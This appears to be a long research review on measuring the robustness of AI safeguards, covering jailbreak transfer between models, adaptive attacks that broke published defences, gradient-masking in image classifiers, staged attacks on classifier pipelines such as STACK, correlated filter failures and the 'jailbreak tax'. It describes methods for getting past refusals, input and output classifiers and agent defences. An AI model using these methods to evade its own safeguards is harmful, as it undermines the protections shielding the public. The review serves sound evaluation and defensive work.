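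This matters for estimates of risk because the attacker sends the target only harmless requests while she prepares, so a company watching for suspicious queries would see none from her until she tried the finished attack. However, imitation had almost no effect between models of the same family. The targets were also all open models without the filters of a commercial product, and training a surrogate on harmless conversations would reveal very little about what those filters block.

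### An earlier model as the surrogate

A developer testing a new model can use its previous model as a substitute. The two probably have more in common than models from different companies, and the developer may already have many attacks on the old one. But the developer has usually trained the new model to resist such attacks. Similarity between the models is then a poor guide to whether attacks will carry over, because the training targeted the weaknesses the models would otherwise share.

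OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that reused attacks developed against earlier models. OpenAI instructed attacker models, including GPT-Red, to jailbreak past GPT models. It gathered their prompts into a fixed set covering biological, violent and cyber harms, and measured how often each model refused them. It ran the models without the product's classifiers and other safeguards, so the test covers only the models' own refusals. Astra refused at high rates, and its predecessors, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often. OpenAI says the lower scores are expected because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models.

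OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of "cyber jailbreak evaluations", while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI did not say there whether the prompts came from the same fixed set. If they did, some of the difference reflects the choice of prompts.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally robust. Of 1,000 possible prompts, 100 succeed against each model, including 50 that succeed against both. If a tester collects the 100 that succeed against the old model and runs them on both, the old model refuses none and the new one refuses half. If she collects the 100 that succeed against the new model instead, the results are reversed. The bias in OpenAI's comparison is probably smaller, because its attackers targeted several past models and the set may also include failed attacks. But we can't tell how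 large the bias is from the refusal rates alone.

The comparison shows whether old attacks still work, which developers need to know because many real attackers copy jailbreaks that have worked for others. The comparison can't show how long a determined attacker would need to find a new jailbreak for Astra, because the attackers wrote their prompts for other models. To measure that, the tester should have the same attacker search for jailbreaks directly on each model, with the same budget, and compare the results.

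In OpenAI's multi-turn test, attackers talk to the model, read its answers and change their approach. The model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Because the attackers adapt to whichever model they face, their prompts favour the newer model much less than fixed prompts would, although their general strategies may still come from work on older models.

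Half the prompts in the fixed set came from a held-out attacker, whose attacks OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra might have learned to recognise the style of the attackers used in training without becoming harder to jailbreak in general, so the refusal rate on the held-out half is more informative than the overall rate. An overall rate of 95% could mean 95% on both halves, or 100% on the familiar attacker and 90% on the held-out one.

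A high score on that half would be good evidence that the training works on attacks from at least one unfamiliar source. The evidence would be stronger if the two attackers were very different, since attackers built in similar ways may produce similar prompts. But a high score would not make the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol fair, because the held-out attacker also targeted past models.

### Shared collections of attacks

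Evaluators also collect attacks from many people and run them on many models. Gray Swan holds public contests in which participants attack anonymous models for prize money, and uses their attacks in its benchmarks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results, with reports on 78 model releases by early December 2026. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. The company keeps the test items private so they do not end up in training data.

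OpenAI's system card includes results from one of these collections, 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

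These attacks have an advantage over OpenAI's own prompts, because many competing people will probably produce more varied attacks than a few attacker models. But the contests took place months before Astra's release, so the result again mostly measures transfer. Whether the comparison is fair to GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which models the participants attacked. The collection favours Astra if those models included Sol or a close relative. The comparison is much fairer if the attacks were not developed on either model or a close relative of one.

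The same problem affects any ranking based on such a collection. Every attack was included because it worked on some model, so models on which many of the attacks were found look worse than they should. A model with unusual weaknesses looks better than it should, because attacks that work only on that model are missing. Organisers could reduce the first bias by scoring each model only on attacks found against the others, as Liu and colleagues did when they left the target out of the group they attacked. Each model would then be scored on a slightly different set of attacks.

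Live contests avoid the second bias because people attack each model directly. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But these rates depend on how participants spend their time. Someone who sends 300 unsuccessful messages to a strong model lowers its rate much more than someone who gives up after three.

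Collections also go out of date. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If a developer has blocked the attacks in a collection, its next model will score better even if new attacks are as easy to find as before. Private collections should last longer, but people can rediscover the same attacks and publish them.

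Rankings may also compare different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that partly measures whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, and runs open models itself without safety classifiers. This is a reasonable picture of what an attacker faces, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out. But a closed model may score higher because of its classifiers, even if the model itself is no better at refusing. To compare the models alone, an evaluator would need the closed model's developer to provide a version with the classifiers switched off.

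## Does access to a system's internals lead to stronger attacks?

White-box access can't make a tester's best possible attack any worse, because she can ignore what she sees inside the target. But she still has to find that attack, and a search that relies on gradients will fail if the gradients are misleading. This happened repeatedly with image classifiers. Researchers published defences that seemed to withstand white-box attacks, and others soon broke most of them by changing how they searched.

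### Defences that hide their gradients

The usual white-box attack on an image classifier changes a picture in many small steps, each along the gradient of the classifier's loss. The attacker keeps the total change within a fixed limit, so that the picture still looks the same to a person.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can disrupt this search. A component whose output changes in jumps, such as one that rounds pixel values, has no useful gradient. A component that behaves randomly gives a different gradient each time. A very long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient almost to zero or make it enormous. In all three cases the attack may fail even though many slightly altered pictures would still fool the classifier.

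One defence they studied, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and so does 0.67. Most small changes therefore don't change what the classifier receives. The defence's designers built a white-box attack for these rows and trained their classifier to resist it. Under that attack, the classifier still correctly labelled 80% of a standard set of small photographs.

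In the designers' own tests, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 67% on pictures altered to fool a different classifier. At least 13% of the pictures therefore fooled it in this transferred attack but not in the white-box attack.

### Substituting a component on the backward pass

A neural network runs forward to compute its answer and backward to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the awkward component on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where x is the picture, g is the awkward component and f is the rest of the network. Many such components change the picture only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing when she computes the slope:

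gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

Suppose g rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, and one pixel has a brightness of 0.42. The rest of the network receives 0.4, where its loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness. The true gradient of the whole system is zero, because 0.43 also rounds to 0.4. The substitute gives a gradient of 2, so the attacker brightens the pixel in steps of 0.01. The first few steps don't change the loss, but at 0.46 the pixel rounds to 0.5, and the loss rises by about 0.2.

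The attack replaced the jumps in the thermometer encoding with a smooth ramp and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 30%. A classifier given the same kind of training without the encoding had about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training the classifier against the designers' weak attack.

The search uses the version with the substitute component, M, only to choose the direction of each step. The real defence, D, processes every new picture, and its output determines whether the attack has succeeded, so there can be no false alarms. This method can still miss attacks if M is such a poor guide that the search never reaches the pictures that would work.

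Judging on D at every step matters a lot. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute on both passes, which amounts to attacking M and replaying the result on D. This was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defence, probably because small errors in M add up over many steps when nothing corrects them. But their attacks took between 100 and 10,000 steps. A tester can run that many on a copy in a laboratory, but probably not on a product that bans suspicious accounts.

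Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that use randomness in a similar way, by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that searching over more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such a search and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten.

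"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the classifier on altered pictures, and their modest claims held up.

### What makes a test adaptive

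A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat the defence being tested. The 2018 results helped make adaptive testing the norm. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

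Even adaptive tests often gave unreliable results. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences, almost all of which had faced some adaptive test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without asking how to change it for their own. Others had tried to maximise a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search might not have produced a picture that fooled the classifier.

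Tramèr and colleagues also found cases where black-box methods, which see only a model's scores or decisions, worked better than gradients. One defence used a component designed to make the network's output change sharply in response to tiny changes in the input. In such cases, an attacker can learn more by testing changes to the input than by computing a gradient.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into rules for testers. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. They should attack the whole defence, not one part of it, and they should not rely on the attack that the designers used in training. They should also check that doubling the number of steps doesn't produce more successes. If it does, they stopped the attack too early.

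A useful diagnostic is to compare attacks that have different levels of access. Anyone with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If a black-box attack transferred from another model does better, as with thermometer encoding, the white-box search is faulty and its result overstates the system's robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks picture by picture, because average success rates don't show whether two attacks succeed on the same pictures. If each succeeds on 30% of pictures, the share vulnerable to at least one could be anything from 30%, if the attacks succeed on the same pictures, to 60%, if they have none in common.

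Testers can also use a modified system to check the attack itself. For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing any new attack on deliberately weakened models.

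Passing the diagnostic is weaker evidence than failing it, since a white-box attack may beat every transferred attack just because the transferred attacks are all bad. But the comparison takes fairly little time, so a tester with full access should still use a few of her 200 hours on transferred attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model researchers mostly returned to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that designers usually tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or ran a standard search method without adjusting it. The team chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked each with whatever method they thought most likely to work. They considered attackers with access to the model's internals (white-box access), attackers who could see its output scores, and attackers who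 could see only its finished text.

Their methods fell into four families. Gradient methods worked much like GCG, the white-box suffix search. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposed prompts and was trained to raise the score each one received. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth family was human testing, in a contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

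Nasr and colleagues succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the defences, the majority of which had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. Against Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, fixed attacks from a standard set of simulated agent tasks succeeded about 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still let through 71% of attacks. A few months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had also reported that adaptive attacks broke all eight of the agent defences it covered.

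Part of the gap between static and adaptive scores may come from the number of attempts. The reinforcement-learning attack, for instance, ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each case, and repetition alone can raise a success rate. Real attackers can also keep trying, so the repetition doesn't make the adaptive scores wrong, but a product that bans accounts might resist attacks better than those scores suggest.

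### Are gradients any use for text?

Nasr and colleagues think gradient methods are still unreliable for language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so the gradient at one prompt is a poor guide to the next. Gradient search also takes many queries. A typical GCG run uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 queries) to produce one 20-token suffix.

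This is more an expert judgement than an experimental finding, because the paper used gradients against only one of the 12 defences. That defence, RPO, adds a specially optimised prompt to block jailbreaks. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker without gradients would therefore have lost nothing in this case, though a two-point difference hardly shows that gradients are worse.

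When a gradient attack on an image classifier did worse than a black-box attack, the defence was usually hiding the gradients. Gradient methods may simply be weak against language models, so the same result there wouldn't point to a flaw in any particular defence.

Knowing how a defence works may help an attacker more than seeing inside the model. Another of the 12, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON treats this as a sign that something the agent read is controlling it. The evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, beat MELON 76% of the time without any description of how the defence works, and 95% of the time with a full description.

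On a subset of the challenges, people did better still, succeeding on all of them compared with 69% for the evolutionary search. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean a typical person would beat the program. The participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which an outside attacker often can't.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that gradients are more useful than Nasr and colleagues' judgement implies. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), a variant of GCG estimated each gradient from the model's internal activations instead of computing it exactly. It did about as well as the original, and both did far better than random suffixes. As with the backward-pass substitute, an approximate gradient was enough because the search still tested each candidate on the real model. But the random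 suffixes were single guesses with no search. To isolate the value of the gradient, the experiment needed a baseline that tested and selected random proposals in the same way.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can improve the search methods. The agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received more than 30 published white-box attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new versions. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got it to label 19 of 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction as safe, and the agents' best method raised that to 32. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the success rate on 50 test cases rose from 82% to 100%.

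The agents had developed the second method on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the model produce random strings of words. The finished method then used MetaSecAlign's own gradients to build each attack, so the agents had transferred a way of searching rather than a set of attacks. This is another use for a modified system, since a tester can improve her tools on any model and save her limited time with the target for the final search.

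These results count against Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences, and the best agents broke only 21% of the realistic defences. *Claudini* shows that agents have since become useful, although they mostly recombined existing ideas and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. People also still chose the search's target output, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that choosing the right objective was a large part of the work.

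Neither 2026 paper compares levels of access directly. *Claudini* gave every method white-box access, so it shows how much a better search can achieve with the same access. To measure the value of access, an experimenter would give equally skilled attackers the same target, goal and budget, and vary only what they could see. The RPO and MELON results come closer to this design, but they cover one defence each, and the RPO comparison also changed the search method.

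### The dispute over white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need white-box access even if the public will only ever have black-box access. A black-box auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so what she finds depends on what she thinks to try. Gradient searches produce attacks that she would be very unlikely to think of, such as strings of apparent nonsense. Many black-box attacks estimate gradients from large numbers of queries, which is slower than computing them directly, as a white-box auditor can.

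They concede that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones on language models, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective attacks. But they argue that different methods find different flaws, so an auditor should have both. The later results from Nasr and colleagues fit this reasonably well. Those results weaken the argument that white-box attacks are generally stronger, but not the argument that black-box attacks alone may miss some flaws.

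Access also helps with measurement. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words can estimate its behaviour without repeated sampling. If a harmful answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the chance of that answer is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. An auditor who sees the probabilities can calculate this from a single run, whereas seeing the answer even once by sampling text would take about a million tries on average. The calculation covers only that exact wording, and the same harmful content can be worded in many ways.

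Internals can provide evidence that doesn't come from attacks. In Casper and colleagues' example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, she can only look for pandering in conversations, but white-box access also lets her train a small classifier to guess from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. But as with a failed attack, a better attempt might have succeeded.

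Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had already made the opposing case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), drawing on experience with security products. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give little priority to the attacks researchers study. In slides for a 2023 talk, they report searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients. They also examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks.

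This evidence is weaker than it looks. A successful gradient attack would ideally make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not be among the uncertain cases. Incident reports are also unlikely to record how an attacker found an input. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by saying that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. The evidence predates GCG and AI agents that can write attack software, which make gradient attacks available to people with much less expertise.

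Their argument about effort is stronger. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which would miss the time these people spent thinking. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most attackers are like that. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders usually can't even query.

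Athalye and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They say a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues give little credit to a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day. The disagreement is largely about the purpose of the test. A day of computing might deter a spammer making small profits, but not a government.

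Casper and colleagues have the better case when the goal is to find flaws to repair, since extra access gives the tester more ways to search and she can ignore whatever doesn't help. But extra access also increases the risk that the model or its design will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock version that they can fully access, and then running those tests on the real model through the developer's systems. The results on MELON suggest that a language model's developer should start by sharing a description of its defences, which is much easier to provide than the weights.

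Evaluators estimating the risk from real attackers should follow Apruzzese and colleagues and give testers the access those attackers have. For a model with published weights, that is white-box access. For a closed product, an attack found with white-box access is still an input that anyone could send, so it reveals a real weakness. But the time the tester took to find it may be a poor guide to how long an outsider would take. If someone publishes the attack, others can copy it without having to search for it.

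A failed attack supports the claim that no practical attack exists only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak system. A failed white-box attack on an image classifier can meet this standard if it passes the checks Carlini and colleagues recommend. For a language model, it is much less convincing on its own, because the gradient search might have failed even if the model were weak. The tester should also report failed attempts by skilled people and by adaptive black-box methods, all made with full knowledge of the defence.

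## What is learned by removing or isolating layers of protection?

An evaluator with enough access can attack the model with its filters off, send text straight to one filter, or run the whole safeguard pipeline and record which part blocked each message. She then knows where an attack fails, which a customer of the released product may never learn. But the parts affect one another, so results from testing one part alone can mislead her about the whole pipeline.

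In the pipeline McKenzie and colleagues define, the input and output classifiers each block any text whose harm score reaches a threshold. The model may also refuse, so an attack must get past three layers.

In one test using a request about chemical weapons, the blocking threshold was about 0.047 for the input classifier and 0.011 for the output classifier. The plain request scored 1.00, so the input classifier would have blocked it. The model on its own refused the request, and its refusal scored only 0.0007 on the output classifier. A tester who saw only that score might think the output classifier had missed something, but the refusal contained nothing harmful. After a persuasive rewording, the model complied, and its answer scored 0.996. A tester therefore needs harmful answers to test the output classifier properly, and a model that refuses won't produce them.

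### Two dimensions of access

McKenzie and colleagues describe access to a pipeline by its visibility and its separability. Visibility is the familiar difference between white-box and black-box access.

Separability concerns whether an attacker can deal with a pipeline's components one at a time. In a separable pipeline, she can query each component on its own. In a semi-separable one, every message goes through the whole pipeline, but she can tell which component blocked it. In an inseparable one, she learns only that the attempt failed.

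Anyone with fully separable access to a product could use the model without its filters, so they would not need to attack the filters. But attackers can have this kind of access to a similar pipeline, and some companies offer their filters as separate services. A developer can also give an evaluator fully separable access.

A tester can find a successful attack much more easily if she can work on each layer separately. Suppose one phrase in 1,000 gets a message past the input classifier, and one in 1,000 gets the answer past the output classifier. If she sees only whether the whole attack worked, she has to guess both phrases at once, which takes about a million tries on average. If she can tell which classifier blocked her, she can find one phrase and keep it while she looks for the other, which takes about 2,000 tries. Real searches are more efficient than random guessing, and the two phrases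 may interfere, but the advantage is likely to remain large.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make all refusals look alike, and to run every message through all the stages so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it. If a product does this and the evaluator's copy doesn't, breaking through the product's protections will take an outsider more effort than breaking through the copy's takes the evaluator.

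### Attacking a pipeline in stages

To test this kind of search, McKenzie and colleagues built six pipelines around Qwen3-14B, an open model, each using a different model for its classifiers. They ran 4,000 harmless queries through each pipeline and set the thresholds so that it refused about 15% of them. Few products could refuse that many, so the filters were stricter than a practical version would be. Higher thresholds would relax the filters, so the attacks that succeeded should still work.

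Most of the main results concern ClearHarm, a set of requests about weapons written so that any compliant answer must contain dangerous information. An attack on a request counted as successful if at least one attempt produced an answer that an automatic judge gave the highest score for being both specific and convincing.

The team judged Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which rewords requests using persuasion techniques, to be the best of three standard attacks. With 40 rewordings per request, PAP succeeded on 99% of the ClearHarm requests against the bare model but on none against the strongest pipeline. The classifiers in that pipeline were an ordinary Gemma 2 model given a short prompt and a few worked examples.

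The team's own attack, STACK, finds a way past each component in turn and combines the results into one input. It succeeded on 71% of the requests against the same pipeline when the team could see which component had blocked each attempt, and on 33% when they developed the classifier part of the attack on a proxy pipeline and transferred it.

The gap between 71% and 33% is an imprecise measure of how much the feedback helps, because the attacks also differed in computing time and in how they were selected. The 71% attack took 507 hours on a high-end processor, while the transferred attack took 15. The 71% figure is also the best of four finished attacks. For the transferred attack, the team saved time by testing candidates on the target's separate components before choosing which to use. An attacker who could query only the whole pipeline would find that choice harder, so 33% may slightly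 overstate her success rate.

Still, computing power for one attack cost only about $1,000, and for the other about $30, excluding the team's earlier experiments. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a plainer account of the work, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that their pipelines don't fully reproduce commercial ones, which probably use much larger models. But attacking one component at a time also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, some of which the developers then fixed.

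### Rankings that change when the filters return

PAP beat STACK on the bare model, but on the full pipeline PAP succeeded 0% of the time and STACK 71%. STACK includes text meant for the classifiers, which can distract the model from the harmful question. When the classifiers are off, that text can still distract the model but no longer helps the attack. A tester who compared the two attacks only on a copy without classifiers would choose PAP and then find that none of her attacks worked on the product.

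This is consistent with the earlier argument about relaxations. The filters only block, so any STACK input that beat the pipeline should also beat the bare model. But this applies to each attack separately, so evaluators can't use it to predict which of two attacks will lose more of its successes when they restore the filters.

The comparison favours STACK somewhat, because the team tuned it to this pipeline. But the order also changed between two standard attacks that nobody had tuned to any of the pipelines. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests, the shares of requests on which the two attacks succeeded were:

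| Classifiers around the model | PAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare model) | 65% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen3 with a prompt | 33% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 with a prompt | 12% | 0% |

On StrongREJECT, ReNeLLM did better than PAP against the bare model but worse against every pipeline, even though it had 200 attempts per request to PAP's 40. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many StrongREJECT requests also have legitimate uses, so PAP can make both the request and the answer look innocent. That would help against filters as well as the model. On ClearHarm, ReNeLLM got past the WildGuard pipeline on every request and PAP on only 64%, so the ranking of attacks against a pipeline may also depend on the set of requests.

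The tester can still use the filters-off copy to collect attacks quickly, but she should keep several kinds and replay them on the full pipeline before deciding which kind to develop further.

### Why bypass rates can't simply be multiplied

A tester who has measured each layer separately can multiply the miss rates to estimate how many harmful requests get past every layer, but only if the layers' mistakes are independent. In that case, if two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% will get past both.

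Suppose 20 of 100 harmful requests use obscure jargon. Each of two filters catches the other 80 requests but misses half of these 20, so each misses 10% overall. Multiplying those two rates predicts that both filters will miss the same request 1% of the time. But even if each filter misses a random half of the jargon requests, both will miss about five of them, which is 5% of the total. If they miss the same ten, the joint rate is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing.

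Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same inputs. If the layers let through shares p₁ and p₂, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. In the example, a joint rate of 5% corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. The correlation can also be negative. If a disguise gets past a filter only when it is too garbled for the model to understand, fewer attacks will succeed than multiplication predicts.

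Real filters can behave much like the ones in the example. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Multiplying those rates gives 1.1% for actions missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A filter made of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own. That filter and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

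A layer's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the stack. When Yang gave the rule-based filter extra rules for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. To find out what a layer contributes, an evaluator should remove it from the full stack and count what now gets through.

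The cause of a correlation is harder to establish, because two filters may share a blind spot or some requests may be hard for any filter. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how difficulty was measured. As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the bare model, with different random choices each time. The runs succeeded on similar requests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards they studied clearly exceeded that figure, so much of the correlation between safeguards may come from the requests and the attack.

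Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn against using the formula on results from separate attacks. Suppose one filter misses 90% of fluent attacks and blocks all nonsense strings, while another does the reverse. A tester who tunes an attack to each filter will report a 90% bypass rate for both. Multiplying the two rates gives 81%, but none of these attacks would get past both filters. One of their seven safeguards did block every prompt with a nonsense suffix and none of the 100 fluent ones.

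In their own experiment, though, attacks on the assembled stack succeeded more often than the separate measurements predicted in every case where the data allowed a useful comparison. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% those measurements predicted.

An evaluator who can test each layer separately can avoid part of this problem by running every attack through every layer, even after one layer has blocked it, and counting the joint failures directly. But the count covers only the attacks she ran. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters. Such an attacker would look for inputs that all the layers miss, so the evaluator still has to attack the whole stack to estimate that risk.

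### What a helpful-only model adds

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse, so it can produce the harmful answers needed to test an output classifier. It also gives a rough upper limit on what a jailbreak could achieve. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a weapon from the helpful-only model, an attacker probably can't get it by jailbreaking the released one. The limit is rough because the training that removes refusals may change the model's abilities, and the testers may not have found the best way to ask.

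The helpful-only model also makes answers easier to score. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic evaluators that all used the same model as a judge. They differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, and did worse on a set of ambiguous answers that excluded refusals. A grader can compare a jailbroken answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question to see how much of the helpful-only answer's content it contains.

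Even with a reference, few graders can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless subjects with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder maths. They either told Llama 3.1 models to refuse one subject or fine-tuned them to do so. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the school maths problems when told to, and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

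They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before refusal training.

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions the model answered, which separates answer quality from the jailbreak's success rate. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. One attack, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, cut accuracy by 91% in relative terms, to about 8% of the problems the model answered.

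The most damaging jailbreak in the study reduced the model's accuracy by 92%, but fine-tuning the refusals away or filling the prompt with examples of compliance largely preserved it. Since some methods recovered nearly all of the model's ability, the refusal training can't have destroyed it, and the losses came from the jailbreaks.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's existing safety training to produce refusals. They reworded maths problems to mention dangerous topics such as bombs, and the baseline was the same problems reworded around harmless oddities such as unicorns. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest jailbreak tax was 26%.

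The experiments showed no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, so ranking attacks by success rate can also mislead. Suppose one attack gets an answer 99% of the time with a tax of 91%, and another gets an answer 20% of the time with no tax. If the unrestricted model would answer every question correctly, the first attack yields about nine correct answers per 100 attempts and the second yields 20, but a tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would rank the first attack higher.

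### Stronger models lose less when jailbroken

Jailbreaking can make a model less capable, and a large loss of capability, or "jailbreak tax", could limit the harm from jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.

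Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger Llama models. The choice of attacks may partly explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hid the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker might.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average jailbreak tax is weak evidence about the attacks that matter most. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box attack, got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. For questions like these, the helpful-only model's score is probably a good estimate of what a capable attacker could get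 from the released model.

It may be a worse estimate for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model works through many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues ran this test on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals could not account for the loss. They advise developers not to assume any tax in a safety case without measuring it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

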